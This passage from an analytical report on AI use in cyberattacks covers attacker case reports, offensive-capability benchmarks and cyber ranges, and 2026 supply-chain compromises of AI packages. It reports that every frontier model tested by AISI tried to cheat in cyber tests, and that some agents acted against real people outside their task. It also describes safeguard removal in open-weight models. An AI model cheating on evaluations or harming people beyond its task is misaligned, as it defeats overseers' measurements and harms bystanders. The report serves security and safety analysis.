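Attackers have also found ways to catch results that their AI agents invent. GTG-10007 told its agents to supply evidence and tested their exploits in a lab. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, had its agents' findings retested before relying on them. Such checks catch many of the errors that GTG-1002's operators had to look for by hand, though they do not stop models from inventing results.

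Anthropic has responded to the complaint about indicators by publishing them for several of the groups in its September 2026 report, so other defenders can now search their own records for the same traces. Microsoft's findings provide the outside evidence critics wanted, though for a different campaign. Both make Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 more believable, but they don't confirm its details.

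Saade had asked why Chinese state hackers would choose Claude. GTG-10007 later used it heavily despite the risk of a ban, presumably because Claude was good at the work. But Google also found a China-linked group, UNC6508, running its own model on hijacked cloud systems during a campaign against US medical facilities, which is closer to what she had expected.

Nobody has properly answered Easterly's main question. The case reports still do not separate what AI added from what ordinary automation would have achieved.

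### Patterns across 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts covers a much wider range of attackers than the case reports. Guru and colleagues summarized each account's activity and matched the techniques in it to the ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. An account could use many techniques, so the shares below overlap.

| What the account used AI for | Share of accounts |
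|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Building attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening or switching off defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a network | 6.5% |

In the second half of the study, observed tool building fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while searches for user accounts rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%. These changes suggest a modest shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out.

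The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The median account used 16, which five years ago might have pointed to a well-funded operation. GTG-1002 used 30 and got the maximum risk score of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across all the accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the number of techniques explains only about 7% of the variation in risk scores.

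Technical skill did little better, correlating at 0.28 with the rest of the score. A beginner can ask a model for help with a dozen techniques in an afternoon, so a long list of them no longer shows much expertise. Guru and colleagues argue that GTG-1002 stood out because it linked its techniques so that Claude could go from one stage of an attack to the next, a kind of linking that ATT&CK had no category for.

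The risk score calls for some caution. Anthropic designed and calculates it by adding up ratings of the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. A high score means a case is worrying, even if the attack failed or never took place. The researchers showed that leaving out technical skill hardly changed the ranking of accounts. But the score gives extra weight to some techniques that attackers use inside networks, which may partly explain why accounts using them were found to be high-risk. The scoring could also partly explain the growing share of riskier accounts.

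### Comparing the study with incident data

Data from victims would be a useful check on the study, but like the UK figures on how attacks began, it rarely shows whether an attacker used AI. Anthropic also supplied 11 months of the study's data for Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, so any figures in that report that come from Anthropic repeat the study's evidence.

Google is better placed to make this comparison because its Mandiant division investigates break-ins for victims. In May 2026, Google said that attackers, like other users, mostly asked language models for help with research and troubleshooting. In Anthropic's study, the most common request was for help building tools. Much of the difference may come from the products people used, since 80% of the accounts in Anthropic's study had used its coding tool. Anthropic also excluded accounts with too little activity to classify,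 which probably removed many people who had asked only a few questions.

ITPro reported that by September John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, thought it safe to assume that all attackers used AI in some way. If he is right, we will soon learn very little from the share of attacks that involve AI. Investigators would learn more by recording what AI did in each attack and how long it took, and comparing this with similar attacks from before 2025.

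### The limits of developers' threat reports

Anthropic suggested that the behaviour it saw in GTG-1002 probably holds for other frontier models, but it could not check this because a developer sees only its own platform. The French-speaking hacktivist had several companies' models check one another's findings, so each company would have seen only part of that campaign.

UNC6508 ran its own model, so no developer could have seen it doing so. Google found out while investigating the intrusions. Developers probably miss some of the most capable attackers in the same way, because those attackers have the most reason to avoid a monitored service and the money to do without one.

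Stolen keys make attacks harder to detect, even on a developer's own platform. The hacktivist switched between keys so that the requests blended in with the real owners' requests. Anthropic caught this campaign, but nobody knows how many similar ones it missed.

The number of banned accounts also doesn't measure the number of attacks, because one attacker may open dozens of accounts, several people may share one, and many accounts never lead to a break-in. Of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study, 560 were used to seek help with malware, but that figure doesn't measure how many victims the malware reached.

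Companies choose which cases to publish, and they have reasons to prefer dramatic ones. Google announced an "era of autonomous attacks" in a statement that also promoted its AI defence product. But as with the open letter, such admissions carry legal risks for the companies, so their commercial interest is more reason to doubt a report's emphasis than to doubt that the attack happened.

The published cases also mostly involve models weaker than the best available. All the cyber operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and said that safeguards greatly limit the harm Mythos can do. Attackers may have failed to get past those safeguards, or Anthropic may not have detected those who did. Either way, the published cases could understate what attackers will do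 once models as good as Mythos are free to download.

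## Controlled tests of how well AI models attack systems

Case reports rarely include failed attacks. In a controlled test, researchers choose the target, fix the budget and count every failure, so they can calculate how often a model succeeds and how much each success costs. The best models of late 2026 solve most of the older tests, and two have broken into a simulated company network that its builders expected to last much longer. But most of these tests have no defenders, and in some, a large part of the attacker's work is already done for the model.

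### Types of test

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver has to break a small, self-contained program or website to find a hidden string. Each puzzle tests a single skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. Tests become less useful for comparing models when scores are high. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* by the research group Epoch AI, the first comparisons of Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used benchmarks on which both scored close to the maximum, which could hide how much better Mythos Preview was at building exploits.

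Other benchmarks use known flaws in real software. One of them, CyberGym, has 1,507 tasks, each of which requires the model to write an input that triggers a flaw. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5% on it in August 2026, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

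Triggering a flaw may only crash a program, and attackers usually want to control it, which is harder. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this with 898 real flaws in open-source programs, the Linux kernel and V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the agent got the source code, a description and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to build a working exploit. A second agent checked that the exploit used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

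Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17%), GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%), and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on only 15. The researchers had switched off standard defences, such as randomising where a program keeps its data in memory. Switching them on cut the success rates substantially, but not to zero. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 on average per flaw attempted, or roughly $260 per working exploit, including the failed attempts. These results are from May 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

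*ExploitBench* (2026) is smaller and stricter. It uses 41 flaws in V8 with all the usual protections on, and divides the work of exploiting each one into 16 stages to show where a model fails. In May, publicly available models failed well before the final stage, while an unreleased model gained the ability to run any code on 18 of the 41. For a human comparison, Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws. In its own runs, Anthropic allowed each model three attempts per flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. Axios reported that when Z.ai compared several models on the benchmark in August, its own GLM-5.3 came third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

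The security company Irregular runs FrontierCyber, a benchmark of real software and hardware with no planted flaws or set attack path. GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's late 2026 models, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels, and found several zero-days that the older model missed, some in widely used software. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

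Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

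None of these designs measures uplift, which takes a comparison of people with and without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift study done for RAND, an American research organisation. Participants had eight hours and the best models of August 2025 as chatbots, but both novices and technical users found the harder puzzles very difficult. People with no security expertise can now solve all of those puzzles using agents, according to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Both the models and the way people used them had changed in the meantime, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much each change contributed. Someone who hands the whole puzzle to an agent contributes very little, so uplift in that case is almost the same as the model's own ability.

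### The Zero Energy range

Zero Energy, the network that OpenAI's two Astra models broke into, is the hardest on which AISI has published results. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems, protected internal traffic and attack-detection software on each machine. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted weak route for models to find.

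The models started with a computer on the network and no passwords. Their goal was to gain administrator control of the research systems, and AISI gave them no other guidance. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported these results:

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
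| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months some news coverage compared with that run were spent building the range, not breaking into it. AISI's 20-hour estimate for a human expert applies only to The Last Ones, which is much easier.

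Twelve successes in twelve runs are also weaker evidence of reliability than they appear, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

The models that got in treated the network as a research problem. They tested hypotheses with experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, failed every time, though AISI notes that more time or different prompting might have helped it.

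AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. The result is therefore good evidence of what these models can do once an attacker has a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can gain one. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the range's next version.

### Time horizons

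A score of 73% is hard to interpret without seeing the tasks, so researchers also describe a model by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the measure for software tasks, and *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied it to hacking.

To calculate it, researchers first time experts on each task, or estimate how long they would need. They then run the model on the same tasks and fit a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write the curve is

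$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes an expert time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is exactly one half. If $h$ is three hours and $b$ is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 45-minute tasks, 50% of three-hour tasks and 20% of twelve-hour tasks. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which can be far shorter or longer.

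AISI uses a stricter threshold of 80%. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, could reach that threshold on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if it had 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from the eight months AISI estimated in November 2025. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

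AISI's tasks then proved too short to measure Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 well. Only six were eight hours or longer, with the longest at twelve, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. If a model never fails, researchers can't tell at what task length its success rate starts to fall. AISI could still calculate a horizon only because the token limit holds the models back. The Astra models are even stronger, so a useful horizon for them would need much longer tasks, and timing experts on week-long tasks is slow and expensive.

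Measured performance also depends on how many tokens a model can use. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. With two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. A larger budget raised the figure to 10.5 hours. The study found that the horizon doubles every 5.7 months, so that increase equals about ten months of progress.

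### Repeated attempts

An attacker may need to succeed only once. The later version of Mythos Preview solved another AISI range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%.

Attempts on a real target aren't independent, because whatever stopped the first attempt will often stop the next. If a model can always break into 30% of companies and never into the other 70%, its average success rate is 30%, but ten attempts on the same company are no better than one. This matters most to a spy who needs a particular company's secrets, since a criminal who will take money from anyone can try another company.

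Attempts also cost money, though not always much. A run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's ranges cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. For most attackers, the risk of being noticed matters more than the money. If each failed attempt had a 20% chance of alerting defenders who then locked the attacker out, the chance of success within ten attempts would fall from 97% to about 68%.

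### How far open-weight models lag behind

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off. Developers can keep safeguards on in the models they sell and restrict the most capable versions to approved users, but this keeps those capabilities from others only until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, about six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index that combines several cyber benchmarks.

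AISI's own tests show open-weight models trailing the frontier by a similar or slightly shorter time. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, though neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out.

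Open models may be further behind the frontier than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of general ability, found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost half compared with private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to public tests. In July 2026, the British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Moonshot AI's earlier Kimi K3 was significantly worse than the newest frontier models at building exploits and at The Last Ones. But AISI estimates the gap using its own tasks and ranges, which are harder to tune for, and its estimates are no longer than Epoch AI's. About half a year is a reasonable working estimate of the gap.

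GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If the six-to-seven-month lag holds, anyone will be able to download a model of similar ability by about May or June 2027. It could happen sooner, because the older GPT-6 Astra also solved Zero Energy. Developers can't recall weights once they are public, and users can often remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The open-weight models' safeguards barely hindered AISI's July tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI asked again.

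Uren (2026) goes too far in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* by arguing that this progress leaves little point in debating who should have access to the most capable models. Half a year is long enough to fix a great deal of software that updates itself, although it helps much less with equipment that its owners update once a year.

In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Attackers with an open-weight model could therefore learn about a flaw from its fix and exploit it before users get the update.

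### The HAWK and RSA results

Devices normally check an update's digital signature before installing it. An attacker who could forge that signature could get devices to accept a fake update without stealing a code-signing certificate or taking over a build pipeline, and the developer's own systems might show no sign of the attack. Weaknesses in signature schemes are therefore especially serious for the software supply chain.

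In July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would cut the work of an attack from $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{64}$. The research took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no real updates at risk.

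In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys, an old form of a very widely used cryptographic scheme (Digg, *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisked research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*, 2026). One gets around older protections on digital signatures. The other concerns factoring these keys in bulk, which recovers the secret numbers behind them. Modern software generally uses longer keys, so the risk is greatest for old devices that still rely on 1024-bit keys and are hard for their makers to update.

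These results avoid a common weakness of benchmarks because nobody had planted a flaw or knew the answer in advance. But companies announce their successes, and nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many other schemes the models attacked and failed to break. Experts also worked with the models in both cases.

### How far the results apply to real networks

Unlike a real company, Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to investigate alerts, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines, which made it easier to search but gave the models fewer ways in.

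Missing protections can inflate a model's results in other tests too. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra attack a browser with up to 64 subagents, and people were not allowed to suggest ideas. The model found several zero-days and took control after 29 hours. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that investigators later realised the tested version lacked some of the released browser's protections.

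Security teams vary in how much they would change the outcome. The US agency CISA had human testers attack two critical infrastructure organisations at the same time, using the same methods. Staff at one cut off the affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded. The testers still took over the whole Windows network at both, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). A test range without defenders may be fairly realistic for organisations like the second.

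Cheating can inflate scores. Every frontier model that AISI checked tried to cheat in its cyber tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the most likely to search the internet for solutions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Searching online can't explain the Zero Energy results, because the models had no internet access. Open internet access has caused worse problems than cheating. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents acted against real people outside their task, and it had resumed most testing by October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

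Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. AISI mostly uses simple software to run its agents. It found that models would probably do better with more than the 100 million tokens it allows per range attempt, which cost less than many companies spend on a day of security consulting. An attacker could also build better tools around the model, or guide it when it gets stuck, as the operators in many of the published cases did. AISI therefore describes its Zero Energy results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

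Forecasts based on these limits have quickly become outdated. In June 2026 *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an academic study of models in simulated networks, concluded that they were "not yet reliable autonomous attackers". Five months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on a network harder than any AISI had used before. No public test has yet measured how reliably models can attack a defended network, though AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges. Such defences will increasingly use AI, and RAND notes that tests of attack alone don't measure how much AI helps defenders.

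## Compromised software packages that reached AI developers

In 2026 attackers put malware into several packages that AI developers and their customers use. Victims and investigators have described four of these attacks in detail: two on LiteLLM, one on Axios, and one on TanStack, a set of libraries for building web applications. Each time, attackers took over an account, token or build pipeline that other people's tools relied on, and those tools automatically downloaded the malicious version.

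Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). An attacker who instead infects an already popular package doesn't have to persuade anyone to install it. The malware can then steal programmers' publishing credentials, which let the attacker infect the packages those programmers maintain. PyPI expects this cycle to continue as long as the attacks yield new credentials.

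### LiteLLM in March

LiteLLM usually holds the keys to every AI model a company uses. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of it. They got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build pipeline. An earlier compromise of Trivy had exposed a token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reported early evidence that the attackers had bypassed the project's pipeline and uploaded the packages straight to the registry. The public source code stayed clean, so inspecting it would not have revealed the attack. On infected machines, the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

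The attack was part of a longer campaign by a group known as TeamPCP. Datadog Security Labs found that the campaign had already reached Trivy, npm, the internal code repositories of Aqua Security (which makes Trivy), and the security company Checkmarx. Three days after LiteLLM, it reached Telnyx, a package for making phone calls from software. Security tools are attractive targets because companies often run them in pipelines that hold their publishing credentials. Martin reported that Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

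A programming mistake exposed the attack. The malware started copies of itself in an endless loop, which crashed the machines it was meant to steal from, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the attack. Without the mistake, the malware might have stayed online longer.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI says it quarantined them 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, having received the first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. The difference matters to anyone checking old records for an infected download, although LiteLLM's advice to users covered a wider period, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC.

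Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program, did not receive the malicious release because the image specifies the exact version of each dependency. Other people were exposed without having chosen LiteLLM, because they used a tool for building AI agents that downloaded it as a dependency.

LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced its maintainers' credentials and hired Mandiant to investigate. According to its *Security townhall updates*, LiteLLM also checked its last 20 versions and found no sign of tampering, and the security company Veria Labs independently reviewed that result. On 30 March it published a clean version from a rebuilt pipeline.

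### Axios and OpenAI's certificate

The infected versions of Axios appeared the next day and stayed online for about three hours, according to CPO Magazine. They installed a remote access trojan, malware that lets an attacker control a computer from a distance. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026) reported a suspected link to North Korea.

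Two settings in OpenAI's workflow left it exposed. The workflow identified outside code by a floating tag, which the code's owner can move to a newer version at any time, rather than by a commit hash, which identifies one exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages, so it could install a release only minutes old. A one-day minimum would have kept the infected version out.

OpenAI believes the attackers probably did not get its signing certificate. It cites when the malware ran, when the signing job received the certificate, and other factors it does not name. Outsiders cannot check this reasoning because OpenAI has not published the job's records.

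A fake OpenAI app signed with the certificate would still have failed Apple's default checks unless Apple had notarized it, meaning scanned and approved it automatically. OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new notarizations under the old certificate and confirmed that all the earlier ones were its own. It then gave users until 8 May to update their Mac apps before it revoked the certificate.

Revoking the certificate at once could have blocked genuine copies of ChatGPT that people had not yet updated. The delay also carried some risk, because a user who overrode Apple's warnings could still have opened a fake app. OpenAI has found no evidence that anyone misused the certificate, accessed user data or altered its software.

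### TanStack, OpenAI and Mistral

On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in two batches about six minutes apart, according to a TanStack notice reposted in Backlist's *Supply-chain compromise hits 42 TanStack npm packages* (2026). One of the packages had about 12.7 million downloads a week, according to NewMaxx's *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (2026).

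The malware was a worm that spread without anyone directing it to each new victim. When it infected a programmer's machine, it stole the tokens it found there and used them to publish infected versions of that programmer's other packages. By the next day, the security companies Aikido and Snyk had counted 373 malicious versions across at least 169 packages.

Researchers called it Mini Shai-Hulud, after Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in a similar way in September 2025. NewMaxx attributes the new worm to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM. According to NewMaxx, the malware also included a wiper that activated when a victim revoked a stolen token, so victims had good reason to disconnect infected machines before revoking any credentials.

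At OpenAI, the worm infected two employees' devices. It then reached some of the internal code repositories those employees could access and stole what OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) calls "limited credential material". OpenAI says the attackers took no other information or code from those repositories. It found no evidence of harm to customer data, production systems or intellectual property, which would include its model weights.

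The affected repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI does not say whether the certificates were among the stolen credentials. It replaced them all and told Mac users to update again, this time by 12 June. The previous deadline, for the certificate exposed through Axios, had passed three days before the worm appeared.

After the Axios attack, OpenAI started to introduce stronger controls, including a minimum age for new packages. Six weeks later, the worm infected two devices that did not have these controls yet. According to OpenAI, the new settings would have prevented the download.

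The French AI developer Mistral was both a victim and a distributor of the malware. Within four hours of the first TanStack release, the worm had led to infected versions of Mistral's software development kits, which customers use to connect their programs to its models. Mistral (2026) traced the problem to one developer's device and found no effect on its main infrastructure.

The nine infected versions on npm did not work because they relied on a missing file. The one on PyPI worked and stole credentials from any Linux machine that loaded it. Mistral's infected versions stayed online for roughly three hours on each registry, and the company closed its investigation on 14 May. LiteLLM's users were safe this time because LiteLLM contacts Mistral's models directly rather than through Mistral's kit.

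OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm after both the Axios and TanStack attacks, but its statements do not distinguish the firm's findings from OpenAI's own. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software and was also a victim of the TanStack attack, gave Mandiant access to its logs for an independent audit after finishing its own investigation. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the attackers never got beyond the company's GitHub environment.

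### LiteLLM in October

The second LiteLLM compromise began on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to one of the company's internal systems. Colleagues quickly spotted the error, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). Overwriting a public file does not remove copies that other people have already made, so even a briefly exposed key remains a risk until its owner cancels it.

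An attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days later. The key gave access to an experimental platform where AI agents wrote changes to LiteLLM's code. LiteLLM had let the platform submit those changes with a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The agents only needed permission to propose changes, but the token gave its holder control of every repository. It also bypassed two-factor authentication, because GitHub had issued it after the owner logged in.

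The attacker then collected two engineers' tokens and tried to change the release system so it would build LiteLLM from a malicious copy of the code. LiteLLM's approval rules blocked the first attempt. The attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off, which left more obvious traces in the logs.

Releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That same week, LiteLLM had relaxed this requirement to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the requirement anyway, so the change may have made the attack harder to notice, but the attack didn't depend on it.

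The malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, went online on 21 October at about 11:40 UTC. The LiteLLM team noticed shortly before 13:00, and PyPI's copy was frozen by 13:23. The Docker images took almost another hour because the team had to wake the people who had access to them. Users of the official image had been safe in March, but this time anyone who downloaded the version labelled "latest" got the malware, according to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026).

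The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected computer, even if the program did not use LiteLLM. It searched for saved browser passwords, cloud credentials, tokens for AI coding tools and the AI model keys stored in LiteLLM's database. It did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise release.

LiteLLM responded by removing all but one member from its GitHub organisation and cancelling all its tokens, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had reached. It also admitted that some of its first-day updates were wrong. Its final account is unusually frank about its errors, which makes it more believable than a statement that only lists what the attackers failed to take.

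### How a malicious package can have valid provenance

A provenance attestation is a signed record of where and how a package was built. When a project publishes through a service such as GitHub Actions, the service confirms which workflow is running and which repository it is running from. The publishing tool adds this information and a fingerprint of the package to the record, then signs it. A user's software can then check that the package matches the record and that the record came from the project's usual pipeline.

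Attestations, which record that a release came from a project's normal publishing pipeline, would help against an attack like the one on LiteLLM in March. The attackers had a stolen publishing token but did not use the pipeline, so they could not have produced such a record. PyPI recommends attestations because they let users notice when a release did not come from the normal workflow. However, a missing attestation helps only if somebody checks for it, and many installation tools accept packages without one.

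The TanStack attackers exploited a misconfiguration in TanStack's pipeline and used it to publish infected packages under the project's own identity, according to Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust*. The packages therefore had valid signatures and attestations, which correctly identified the pipeline that built them but could not show that an attacker was controlling it at the time.

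In its account of the October attack, LiteLLM confirmed that its own hijacked pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. After March, LiteLLM had begun to sign its Docker images and had adopted Trusted Publishers, a system in which PyPI accepts uploads from an approved pipeline using short-lived credentials. These changes made a stolen publishing token much less useful, but they also gave attackers a stronger incentive to target the pipeline, because users now had more reason to trust its output.

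Attestations still have some value after such an attack, because investigators can use them to identify which workflow produced the bad package and start looking there. A stricter check could compare the code used in the build with the code the maintainers had approved. That comparison would probably have exposed the October attack, because the release system was building from a different repository. But an attacker with the owner's permissions might have been able to disable the check or approve the malicious code before publishing.

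Runtime Verification argues that users should stop treating proof of where software came from as proof that it behaves safely. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells services for checking what code does, but the TanStack and LiteLLM cases support it.

### Measured and estimated reach

Download counts exist for both LiteLLM attacks, though different organisations produced them.

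| Malicious release | Time on the registry | Downloads | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, 24 March | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 | PyPI |
| Axios, 31 March | About 3 hours | – | – |
| Mistral's Python kit, 12 May | About 3 hours | – | – |
| LiteLLM, 21 October | 1 hour 44 minutes | About 49,000 | Wiz |

For March, InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gave a much lower figure of over 40,000 downloads. The two counts may cover different periods. PyPI's total works out at about 780 downloads a minute, which would give around 31,000 over the 40 minutes that LiteLLM said the packages were online.

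PyPI also estimated from its count that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations did not specify a version and so received the newest one. It compared downloads of the malicious versions with the package's usual traffic of about 1,700 downloads a minute, assuming that traffic that morning was close to the weekly average.

The October version spread more slowly, at about 470 downloads a minute. Users may have become more careful after March, but differences in the time of day or in how the two organisations counted downloads could also explain the gap. Repeated automated downloads inflate both totals, so neither gives the number of victims.

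The largest figures for the March attack are estimates. In August the security company CloudSEK concluded from a reconstruction that the attack had exposed more than 2,500 organisations and about 430,000 build pipelines. News headlines presented the number of organisations as fact, but the text of *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) says only that the malicious releases "may have exposed" the organisations' credentials.

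The pipeline estimate is more than three times PyPI's download count, so most of those pipelines cannot have downloaded the malware from PyPI. Some may have received it from a company's internal copy of the registry. Others might be counted because a stolen credential could open them, even though the malware never ran on them. A total that combines these different kinds of exposure is a poor measure of how many organisations lost anything.

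There is even less evidence of what the attackers did with the stolen credentials. In October they were testing cloud logins within hours, but five days after the attack no organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting break-in. Some victims may not have discovered a break-in yet, and many will never announce one. Only some will have a legal duty to report what they find.

### How much AI the attackers used

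The attackers did not need AI for the decisive steps in any of these cases. Across the cases, they hijacked a maintainer's account, used a token exposed by a compromised scanner, exploited a badly configured pipeline and logged in with a key LiteLLM had published by mistake. Mini Shai-Hulud spread quickly because it was automated, but a worm can find and reuse tokens by following fixed rules, and computer worms did comparable things decades before language models existed.

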